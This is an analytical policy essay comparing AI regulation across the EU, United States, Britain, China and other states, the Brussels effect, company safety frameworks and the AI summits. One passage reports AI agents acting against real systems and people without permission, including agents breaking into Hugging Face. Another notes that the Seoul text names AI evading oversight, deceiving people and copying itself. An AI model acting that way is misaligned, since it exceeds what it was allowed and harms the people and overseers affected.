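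Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay did not fix the Act's design problems, such as standards meant to serve hospitals, schools and police alike, and too few organisations able to certify products. In her view, companies have only gained "more time to remain uncertain".

The opposite view is that the original dates were never credible. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the Commission blamed the delay on member states that hadn't implemented the law. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, mentions delays with both standards and national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance, according to Gao (2026)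 in the Yicai article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In most of the EU, companies would have faced duties in August 2026 that no authority was ready to enforce. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* stresses that the proposal changed the timing of the high-risk duties but left their content enforceable. The EU's data protection authorities accepted the case for a delay but cautioned against making the start depend too heavily on when standards were ready, and the final text sets fixed dates.

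The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole charge of many AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model. That should make the EU more coherent, although EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists exceptions for police, border control, courts and banks. But Schwab and colleagues note that the Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to make a code of practice generally valid. The Commission had never used that power on Meta, but it can no longer threaten to do so.

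The rescue view is stronger for AI safety standards, because the rules on advanced models started on time. For the high-risk rules, which other governments are more likely to copy, its strength depends on whether the December 2027 start date holds. It might not hold, because the EU plans a wider "digital fitness check" of its technology laws for early 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying on 11 September 2026 that the Act was "fully enforced". That was true of its model rules, but the high-risk duties were still fifteen months away.

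### American states and the federal government

The United States has no general federal AI statute. Three states have passed their own laws on developers of the most advanced models:

| State law | In force from | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
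| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws are binding, but the penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of what the EU could demand from the developer with a €40 billion turnover. The laws also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison in which Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report near misses, or to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

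The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The White House then proposed a national framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator. As of July 2026 Congress had not enacted it, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

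Washington has preferred voluntary arrangements. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release. In the spring of 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let it evaluate early versions of their models, as GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. On 3 December they set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to hire outside auditors and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews,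 according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Outsiders can't easily judge these commitments. In September 2026 a group of policy advocates asked the White House, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Foreign governments can hardly expect the United States to follow a framework they haven't been able to read.

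### Incoherence or a preference for voluntary rules

There is good evidence that the US government is deliberately avoiding binding rules, though a foreign diplomat might read all this as confusion. The domestic framework, the accord and the testing agreements all avoid new regulators. Abroad, the White House rejected global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty" in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in September from a G20 meeting that the United States hosted, opened with productivity and industrial growth.

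The US administration's wish for early access to every frontier model shows that it wants control over the AI industry, though not through law. CERRE, whose research Amazon and Microsoft supported, sees the administration asserting influence over the whole industry to beat China, and concludes that this brings American federal policy closer to the Chinese model.

The evidence for incoherence is that the administration can't impose its preference at home. California's law stayed in force throughout 2026 despite federal hostility, and two more state laws are about to take effect. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which, according to Uuk, was part of the reason the EU was renewing its push for a global pact. That push suggests the EU doubts the American position will last.

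Both readings are right, but about different things. The president alone speaks for the United States abroad, so the country can refuse a binding text as coherently as any other state, but its promise to enforce one would be hard to rely on. Bach and Newman had regulatory export in mind, where a state asks others to adopt its rules. The low score for coherence seems fair for that purpose but would be too low for blocking rules.

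### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain is the clearest case of a state with expertise but no authority to impose penalties. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. Schwab and colleagues count ten British provisions under which public authorities assess AI risks, a third of all such provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they study. They also find that Britain names the risks more fully than any jurisdiction outside the EU framework, but only in documents that make recommendations.

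Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the idea. Ministers kept postponing the bill, and Britain had no AI statute when Schwab and colleagues completed their survey on 30 July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

Other British regulators have strong powers over narrower matters. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing to deal with illegal content online. Counting those powers could raise Britain's score for sanctioning authority to 1, and its product would then rise from 0 to 6, level with South Korea and ahead of the United States. Because one such judgment can change the ranking of the middle powers, it is safer to say only that Britain is weak on one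 component.

### China's rules on public services

China regulates particular services instead of AI in general. It issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on synthetic media and generative AI services in 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads on all of them. Before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

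The tests are unusually specific. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Much of the content that counts as unacceptable is political.

Outsiders have good reason to expect China to enforce its AI rules. In 2022 China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, over Didi's handling of data. CERRE describes Chinese companies as effectively subordinate to the state's aims and says the country's AI policy has been consistent since the 2017 national AI plan.

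But the rules barely cover the dangers that international safety standards address. They exempt organisations that don't offer their models to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train and use a dangerous model internally without registering it. The score of 18 also overstates China's leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so the regulator can't threaten to cut them off from Chinese customers. In Bach and Newman's inequality p × L > C, China has a high p, but L is close to zero for those companies.

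### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models, and providers of AI in sensitive areas such as health care, to assess and manage risks. It doesn't mention catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. According to Schwab and colleagues, only South Korea and the EU attach a binding duty to a property of the model. Their main text also lists a Korean article among the binding evaluation duties on developers, but their abstract says that only the EU has such a duty.

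South Korea's government said it would not impose fines under its AI law for at least a year, and the maximum fine is less than a large developer pays one engineer in a month. The country has real power under other laws. In February 2025 its data protection regulator got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot over privacy concerns.

Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give guidance but can't fine anyone under the law. Japan has also written voluntary guidelines for developers, and Schwab and colleagues list it among the jurisdictions whose risk assessment provisions don't require companies to send the results to an authority. The law is credible in the narrow sense that the government can easily keep the few commitments in it.

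India decided against a general AI law. Its governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing statutes and voluntary measures. They are one of only two instruments in the twenty jurisdictions that mention testing whether people can stop or override a system. In February 2026 the government made labels on AI-generated content compulsory for online platforms. Platforms that don't comply can lose their legal protection for what users post. The government can also exclude a foreign service, as it did in 2020 when it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. No rule ties that power to how safely a company develops its models.

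### Where the components come apart

In July 2026 Britain's institute reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents acting against real systems and people without permission. It could only inform the developers and the public. The EU, by contrast, was about to gain the power to fine developers or withdraw their models, but it learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from "a corporate blog post", as Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained in Gao's article.

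Like Britain, other governments have generally built expertise first and put off obligations. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation. Six were in binding law, and 23 set up institutions or programmes without requiring anyone to be tested.

This makes AI a good test of the theories, because in older industries the side with better experts usually also had the power to punish. If the power to punish is essential, Britain and Japan should have almost no influence over safety standards beyond what their markets give them, however good their scientists. If influence comes from useful results that others can learn from, Britain should have much more of it than its market or laws would suggest, and the EU's fines should matter little in technical bodies. If market size determines influence, the United States should get its way despite its score of 3.

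The EU's case is harder to interpret. Its enforcement powers are only four months old, so if few companies or governments have followed the Act, they may be waiting to see whether the Commission uses those powers. Their not following it would count against Bach and Newman's theory only after the Commission had punished someone or had plainly declined to.

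## Whether companies and other states follow the EU AI Act

In 2019 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, and Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to lead the European Commission, called for AI rules similar to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR was already changing how some companies and governments outside the EU handled personal data, and supporters of an AI law hoped it would have the same kind of influence. While the EU was still negotiating the text of the AI Act, researchers began forecasting how widely companies and governments elsewhere would follow it.

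### The forecasts of 2022

The most detailed forecast was Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published three months before ChatGPT was released. They expected parts of the Act to spread among both companies and governments.

They expected companies to sell EU-compliant products outside the EU mainly in the case of "high-risk" systems, which they put at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Their main reason was the cost of what they call early forking. If the EU requires a change to something basic in a product, a developer that wants a non-compliant version for other markets has to split the product early and maintain both versions from then on. Selling the compliant version everywhere may be cheaper. They thought this likely for medical devices, some worker-management systems and certain legal software, but less likely for credit scoring and government systems,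 whose markets are more regional.

Siegmann and Anderljung gave four reasons why governments might copy the Act. A government might think the EU's text was good and matched its own goals. The EU might promote the text in international bodies. Companies that already complied would lose little if their own country adopted the same rules. The EU might also use trade rules to reward countries that copied the Act. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the most copying in countries that trade heavily with the EU, and thought China was more likely to copy the Act than the United States.

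Alex Engler was more cautious in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. He expected the effect to depend on how a system is built. LinkedIn's algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from one worldwide network of users, so the company can't easily run a European version, and it would probably resist any foreign law that conflicted with the EU's. A firm that builds CV-screening tools already makes a separate model for each job and language, so it could apply the Act's rules only to its European models. Engler also expected websites everywhere to tell visitors when they were chatting with a machine, because adding the notice costs almost nothing.

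Other scholars worried about the effects if the Act did spread. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) summarises their argument. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights but relies on the methods of product safety law, which are better suited to preventing a machine from overheating than to preventing a hiring system from discriminating. Countries that copied the Act would copy this weakness, and their citizens might end up with less protection than the law seemed to promise.

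Most of these forecasts cannot be tested yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest. The EU has required chatbot notices since August 2026, but similar notices elsewhere may have other causes. Since 2019, California has barred companies from using undisclosed bots to deceive customers. An expert on Chile told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI because the national consumer agency recommended it, though industry resisted at first.

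### What companies disclose

The main evidence that companies follow the Act is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's finding that 47% of the firms citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The data come from public disclosures and a company survey, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) adds that more of these firms come from the United States than from any other non-EU country. It argues that separate systems for each market may prove too complex and risky, so companies will adopt the Act as their global benchmark.

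The Act binds any provider whose AI reaches users in the EU, and American companies are the leading suppliers there, as Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, although Euronews reported that the firms based outside the EU had no legal obligation to follow it. A better test would compare companies with and without European customers, and check whether those with European customers follow the Act for products they sell elsewhere.

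The Act can also reach companies through their contracts. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, worked through four business scenarios in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. A company in Lagos that produces credit scores for a European lender may fall under the Act directly. An African bank that buys a system from a European vendor and uses it only in Africa probably doesn't fall under the Act, but the vendor may still pass on restrictions and monitoring duties. If a company tests models or labels data for a European provider of a high-risk system, the Act can require the two to agree in writing on what information and access the provider will get.

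In such cases a company changes its practices because a customer insists, even though no European regulator could fine it. The Act could plausibly spread this way, and researchers surveying corporate disclosures could easily mistake the result for voluntary adoption. But Okoro and Radeljić worked from documents, so they can't say how many African companies have received such demands. They also date important high-risk duties from August 2026, though the Omnibus had already postponed them, so much of the pressure they describe is still to come.

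Privacy policies can show what developers do after a regulator acts against them. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from eleven developers in five countries, up to August 2025. Mistral mentioned the AI Act only in additional terms that divide responsibilities under it between the company and its customers. The GDPR's influence was much clearer. Five developers, including China's DeepSeek, named a "data controller", which is a GDPR term.

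The timing of the changes suggests that companies were responding to enforcement. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. xAI added a section for Europe about three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mostly addressed federal agencies, produced no visible change. The researchers caution that the timing doesn't prove cause, but it fits Bach and Newman's view that companies respond to regulators who can punish them.

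The study is a weak test of the AI Act itself. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the month the data end, and privacy policies are unlikely to discuss tests for biological weapons risks. The study also left out Google's and Meta's main policies, which cover far more than AI. Some developers were replacing the names of particular laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", so a count of citations may miss companies that comply.

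### The Code of Practice and the frameworks that came before it

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is the best place to look for European influence on AI safety, because it covers the most advanced models and nearly all the leading Western developers signed at least part of it. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had more than twenty names but no Chinese developer. Meta, the main Western holdout, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

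Researchers disagree about whether signatories will apply the code outside Europe. Christoph, cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that they mostly won't need to, because a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give European customers extra documents, which cost little compared with building the model. Iradukunda, also cited by Schwab and colleagues, argues that the code becomes a worldwide baseline because its safety measures apply to the model itself, and adapting a model for each market would cost too much.

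Each argument applies to a different part of the code. A developer tests a model once, for every market, to see whether it could help someone build a weapon. But it can limit paperwork to one jurisdiction, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published a compliance framework for California's law. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-handling models from EU users, blaming unpredictable regulation.

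Even where a company follows the same safety procedures everywhere, the code may not be the reason, because most of the large developers had written safety frameworks before it existed. These frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

| Developer | First published framework | Stage of the AI Act at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Still in negotiation |
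| OpenAI | December 2023 | Political agreement reached that month |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Final approval that month |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | February 2025 | In force, with the duties for models six months away |

The Act might have influenced the four frameworks that companies published in February 2025, but all four came out at a deadline that many developers had accepted at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Meta published one of them and then refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

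The code's own effect should therefore show in what it added, such as more outside evaluation and a detailed report on each model for the AI Office. Those reports are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether companies give other governments anything similar. Companies may not be fully meeting even the Act's public duties in Europe, such as the duty to publish a summary of training data, which is the subject of Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

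### What the EU and American states borrowed

The Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, which was revised in 2023. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it organises codes of practice, and allows it to invite model providers to help draft them.

Developers took part, and the code resembles what several of them were already doing. It asks a company to define levels of risk in advance, largely by what a model can do, and to state which safeguards it will use at each level. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of this kind in 2023, and their staff were involved in drafting the code, so the resemblance is more likely to reflect their influence. The American government opposed the code, and its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in the spring of 2025 to object. American practice thus probably shaped a European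 rule without an American law or Washington's support.

California's SB 53 drew on the same practice. It requires developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they have incorporated national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law doesn't appear to have copied the EU's categories. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues in which California's central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules.

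The clearest case of one law on advanced AI shaping another is inside the United States. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law and cut the maximum to $1 million. She presented the result as building on California's framework. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but on fines it moved towards the more lenient state, whereas the Brussels effect would predict a move towards the stricter one.

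### Which foreign laws resemble the Act

To map the twenty jurisdictions, five researchers read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in June and July 2026, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. The researchers recorded a rule as missing only after a complete search. They acknowledge that the EU looks the most complete partly because they drew on the AI Act to build their categories. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately and excluded the United States and China.

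Schwab and colleagues found that other governments had adopted the Act's high-risk classification, but none had adopted by name its separate classification for general-purpose models. Of the 52 definitions they collected, 27 were of generative AI, usually defined by what it produces, and only eight were of general-purpose AI. So the high-risk classification has spread the most, though it has the least connection to AI safety standards of any part of the Act.

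| Country | Status | What resembles the Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | A list of "high-impact" uses, including hiring and loans, and a computing threshold for the largest models | Bans no uses and sets a higher threshold |
| Vietnam | Passed in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Risk levels, with conformity checks for high-risk systems | Three levels, and its own lists |
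| Brazil | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, not yet law | Banned and high-risk uses, with duties for providers | Still a bill |
| Chile | Bill since May 2024 | A government text that one expert called closely modelled on the Act | Stalled |
| Kenya | Bill since February 2026 | Compulsory risk assessment by providers | Still in committee |

South Korea is the strongest case because its law also covers advanced models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this. South Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and covers a model only if it is also state of the art and its potential effects are severe. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore normally fall under the EU's strictest rules but not South Korea's. Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53 also use 10²⁶, so South Korea may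 have combined the EU's method with an American threshold.

Nigeria also has a bill that would impose mandatory duties on providers. The bills in Nigeria, Brazil, Chile and Kenya would all require more of developers than the existing rules in richer places such as Japan and Singapore, but none has passed. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether governments regulate more ambitiously when they have a smaller AI industry to protect, but they say their data can't answer the question.

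Some governments considered following the Act and decided against it. In February 2025 the Swiss government weighed three options, one of which was to join the Council of Europe's AI convention and also align Swiss law with the Act. It chose to ratify the convention and amend existing laws sector by sector. This counts against the forecast that the EU's close trading partners would be the most likely to copy the Act. An expert consulted for the mapping attributed the lack of Swiss rules to reliance on the Act's reach beyond the EU. If the Act already binds Swiss companies that sell to Europeans, a Swiss copy would add costs mainly for companies that don't.

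Copying the AI Act also benefits a government less than copying European data protection law did. The AI Act has no equivalent of the adequacy test that eased data transfers, so a Brazilian developer would have to meet the same European requirements whether or not Brazil passed a similar law. Norway is incorporating the Act because the European Economic Area agreement requires it to, much as Turkey copied REACH because of its customs union with the EU.

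### The Act as one experiment among many

Crum argued in August 2025 that the Act's influence would probably look more like experimentalist governance, in which governments try different methods and learn from one another, than like the Brussels effect. He said it was too soon to measure its actual influence.

Crum also argues that governments regulating privacy could draw on long experience, whereas nobody knows which AI risks will prove serious or what will reduce them. He adds that companies may welcome regulation because it gives customers a reason to trust their products. Users can also switch AI models more easily than they can leave a social network, so he expects a fragmented market in which suppliers tailor products to each country.

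Crum also finds the Act too unsettled to serve as a template. Of its 113 articles, 44 concern high-risk systems, and most set out procedures whose content will come from later standards. He thinks either national supervision of high-risk systems or the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models may eventually crowd out the other. He expects other governments to copy parts of the Act, most plausibly the outright bans, and the EU to learn from those governments.

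Much of this has held up. South Korea and Vietnam adopted parts of the Act, and the EU borrowed from companies and from the OECD. The evidence for his expectation about bans is weaker. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in their sample, but many of them extend older criminal or online safety law to AI. Rules on losing control of AI systems took four different forms, with no common threshold.

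Crum's account of the market fits ordinary applications better than advanced models. A handful of companies build the most capable models and offer much the same model in many countries. Bradford would expect a strict rule to spread under those conditions. Crum also thought the Act barely addressed systemic risks, but the code, published a month before his article, covers loss of control and help with making biological weapons.

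Governments that acted independently would also produce a patchwork of laws. Sabel and Zeitlin's theory also requires them to report their results, compare them and then revise their rules, and there is little sign of that yet. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the mapping require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Half of the jurisdictions have no rule of their own that requires serious incidents to be reported, and none has a body that combines reports across developers. The EU revised the Act in 2026 mainly because standards were late and national authorities were unprepared, not because of evidence from abroad.

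The Brussels effect may also need more time. Bach and Newman counted the followers of European data protection law nine years after the 1995 directive, but the AI Act has been in force for a little over two years.

### Whether the postponement changed foreign bills

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. If other governments had been following the EU's lead, we would expect some of them to have slowed or softened their own plans afterwards.

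| Place | What happened | Relative to the proposal | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI bill lapsed, January 2025 | Ten months before | The prime minister suspended Parliament as he announced his resignation |
| Colorado | Law on high-risk systems postponed, August 2025 | Three months before | Legislators couldn't agree on how to amend it |
| South Korea | Grace period on fines announced, November 2025 | About a week before | Companies needed time to prepare |
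| Vietnam | AI law passed, December 2025 | Three weeks after | |
| Kenya | AI bill introduced, February 2026 | Three months after | |
| Chile | Bill lost government support, March 2026 | Four months after | A new government, after opposition at public hearings |

The published proposal can't have caused the first three events. Expectation of it could in principle have done so, since European companies had publicly asked for a pause by July 2025 and the Commission was known to be considering one. That is most plausible for South Korea, where critics of the law cited the European delay as a reason to wait, but the law still took effect on schedule in January 2026.

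Vietnam and Kenya moved ahead after the proposal, so the delay didn't stop every government that was borrowing the EU's approach. Chile's bill is the only one in the table that lost ground afterwards. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they didn't expect it to pass in its present form, and the obstacles they described were domestic. Brazil's bill had been waiting in the lower house for almost a year when the Commission made its proposal, and it was still waiting in July 2026.

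Legislators may have dropped plans before they became bills, and a list like this would miss them. The delay could also affect what later laws contain. Much of the technical detail behind the high-risk duties will come from harmonised standards, which were late and so helped cause the delay. A country that copies those duties before the standards are ready has to write the detail itself, and its companies may face tests that differ from the European ones.

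## What the AI summits show

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and France was the only host with a binding AI law at the time. The other summits therefore matter most for the claim that states need credible domestic rules, because their hosts tried to shape an international text without such a law.

| Summit | Host's own AI rules at the time | Who endorsed the main text | United States | United Kingdom | China |
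|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | No AI statute | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No AI statute until December 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No, but attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | EU AI Act, in force for six months | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
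| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary guidelines and new labelling rules | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Domestic rules don't explain when the United States and China signed the summits' main texts. China's AI policy was steady throughout, but it did not sign in Seoul and signed at every other summit. The United States refused to sign only in Paris, three weeks after a change of president.

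### Bletchley: a text that suited British policy

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the British government concluded in March 2023 that it was too early to regulate the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one in June, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Shortly before it opened, he said "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate".

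Britain had three main ambitions, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. It wanted a common scientific understanding of the risks, a place for companies to present and improve their safety plans, and cooperation across geopolitical divides. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean much less without it.

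The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", particularly through cyberattacks and biotechnology. The signatories agreed to study these risks together and to build their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They also agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. This wording probably came from British policy, since the UK's March 2023 white paper was called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

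By Bach and Newman's definition, the declaration looks like influence without a statute. But it asked very little of other governments, and a state that wants no binding rule can easily find partners for a non-binding text. Britain got more out of a smaller meeting on the second day, where ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers backed cooperation between governments and companies on testing models, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. China was not in this group.

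The United States came to the Bletchley summit with a firmer rule than Britain, the host. Days earlier, President Biden had ordered developers of models more powerful than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Several of the voluntary initiatives Britain started the week of the summit are still running.

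### Seoul: thresholds that governments never set

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit. The Korean parliament passed its AI law seven months later, so the law can't explain why South Korea was chosen as host or what the summit agreed.

The ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is the most specific text on dangerous AI abilities from the summits. It names two that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example when an AI system deceives people or copies itself without permission. Governments planned to work out thresholds for such risks and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time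 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Britain had persuaded 26 other countries and the EU to accept its agenda, but they agreed only to do further work and were not obliged to finish it. That left the companies to set their own thresholds.

### Whose ideas the company commitments carried

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight commitments. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below the thresholds. The companies agreed to assign responsibility internally,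 be open with governments and the public, and publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* names the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the inspiration for the Seoul commitments. The law firm Freshfields also points to the voluntary principles that large technology companies accepted at the White House in 2023, but it considers the participation of both Chinese and American companies at Seoul a significant step.

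No government required such frameworks at the time. The prospect of regulation may still have encouraged companies to sign, since EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the day the commitments came out. But that can't explain the first frameworks, which already contained the main ideas.

Whether companies kept their promises gives another test of domestic law. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from twelve companies, all of them signatories:

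| Home country | Signatories | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |

The Chinese and French companies did worse than the American ones at keeping their international promises, the opposite of what would happen if strong rules at home made companies more likely to keep them. But the numbers are small, and outsiders probably watch American developers more closely because they build more of the most capable models. A count of public frameworks can also understate what companies do. Mistral, the French signatory, later signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which companies report mostly in confidence. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) notes that 17 Chinese developers made similar voluntary commitments at home, including to define "realistic"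 safety baselines. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published the framework it promised at Seoul.

The published frameworks also fall short of the Seoul commitments. METR found that only eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development, which the commitments require in the extreme case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave the twelve low scores on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Much of the wording was too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. The commitments also let companies revise their approach if they explain the change publicly. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by 2026, according to METR's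 *Published company policies*.

The Seoul summit's clearest effect was to increase the number of companies publishing safety frameworks from three to twelve. Legislators have since built on this practice, as California did in SB 53, and Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account. Here a voluntary international text came before the domestic rules, but legislators might have copied the companies directly, since the first frameworks were already public when governments met in Seoul.

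### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support an international panel that would report regularly on the science of AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs the report. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, a week before the Paris summit, and the second followed in February 2026. The British institute provides the secretariat.

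The report's ideas come from the researchers who write it, with no visible influence from domestic law. Britain contributed an early proposal, money and staff, and companies supply some of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the safety frameworks of Amazon and Naver, a South Korean company, along with assessments of such frameworks by METR and SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling works. The Seoul commitments thus produced some of the material that Bengio's panel now reviews.

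Governments have been less attentive. The leaders at Seoul said they meant to use the report to "guide and align" their policies where appropriate. RUSI reports that the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of it to a back room. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it, and the United States, which supported the first edition, did not back the second. The report has survived these changes, unlike the ministers' thresholds. But it is hard to trace any particular national rule to it, and it makes no policy recommendations that a government could adopt.

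### Paris: a host with rules and no wish to export them

The AI Act's first bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, eight days before France opened the third summit. France seemed to have more domestic authority than any other host, but it did not use that authority to promote the EU's rules. President Macron wanted investment and announced €109 billion of it. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that his account of a European model left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas behind the Act. The Paris summit therefore can't show what happens when a host with credible rules tries to spread them.

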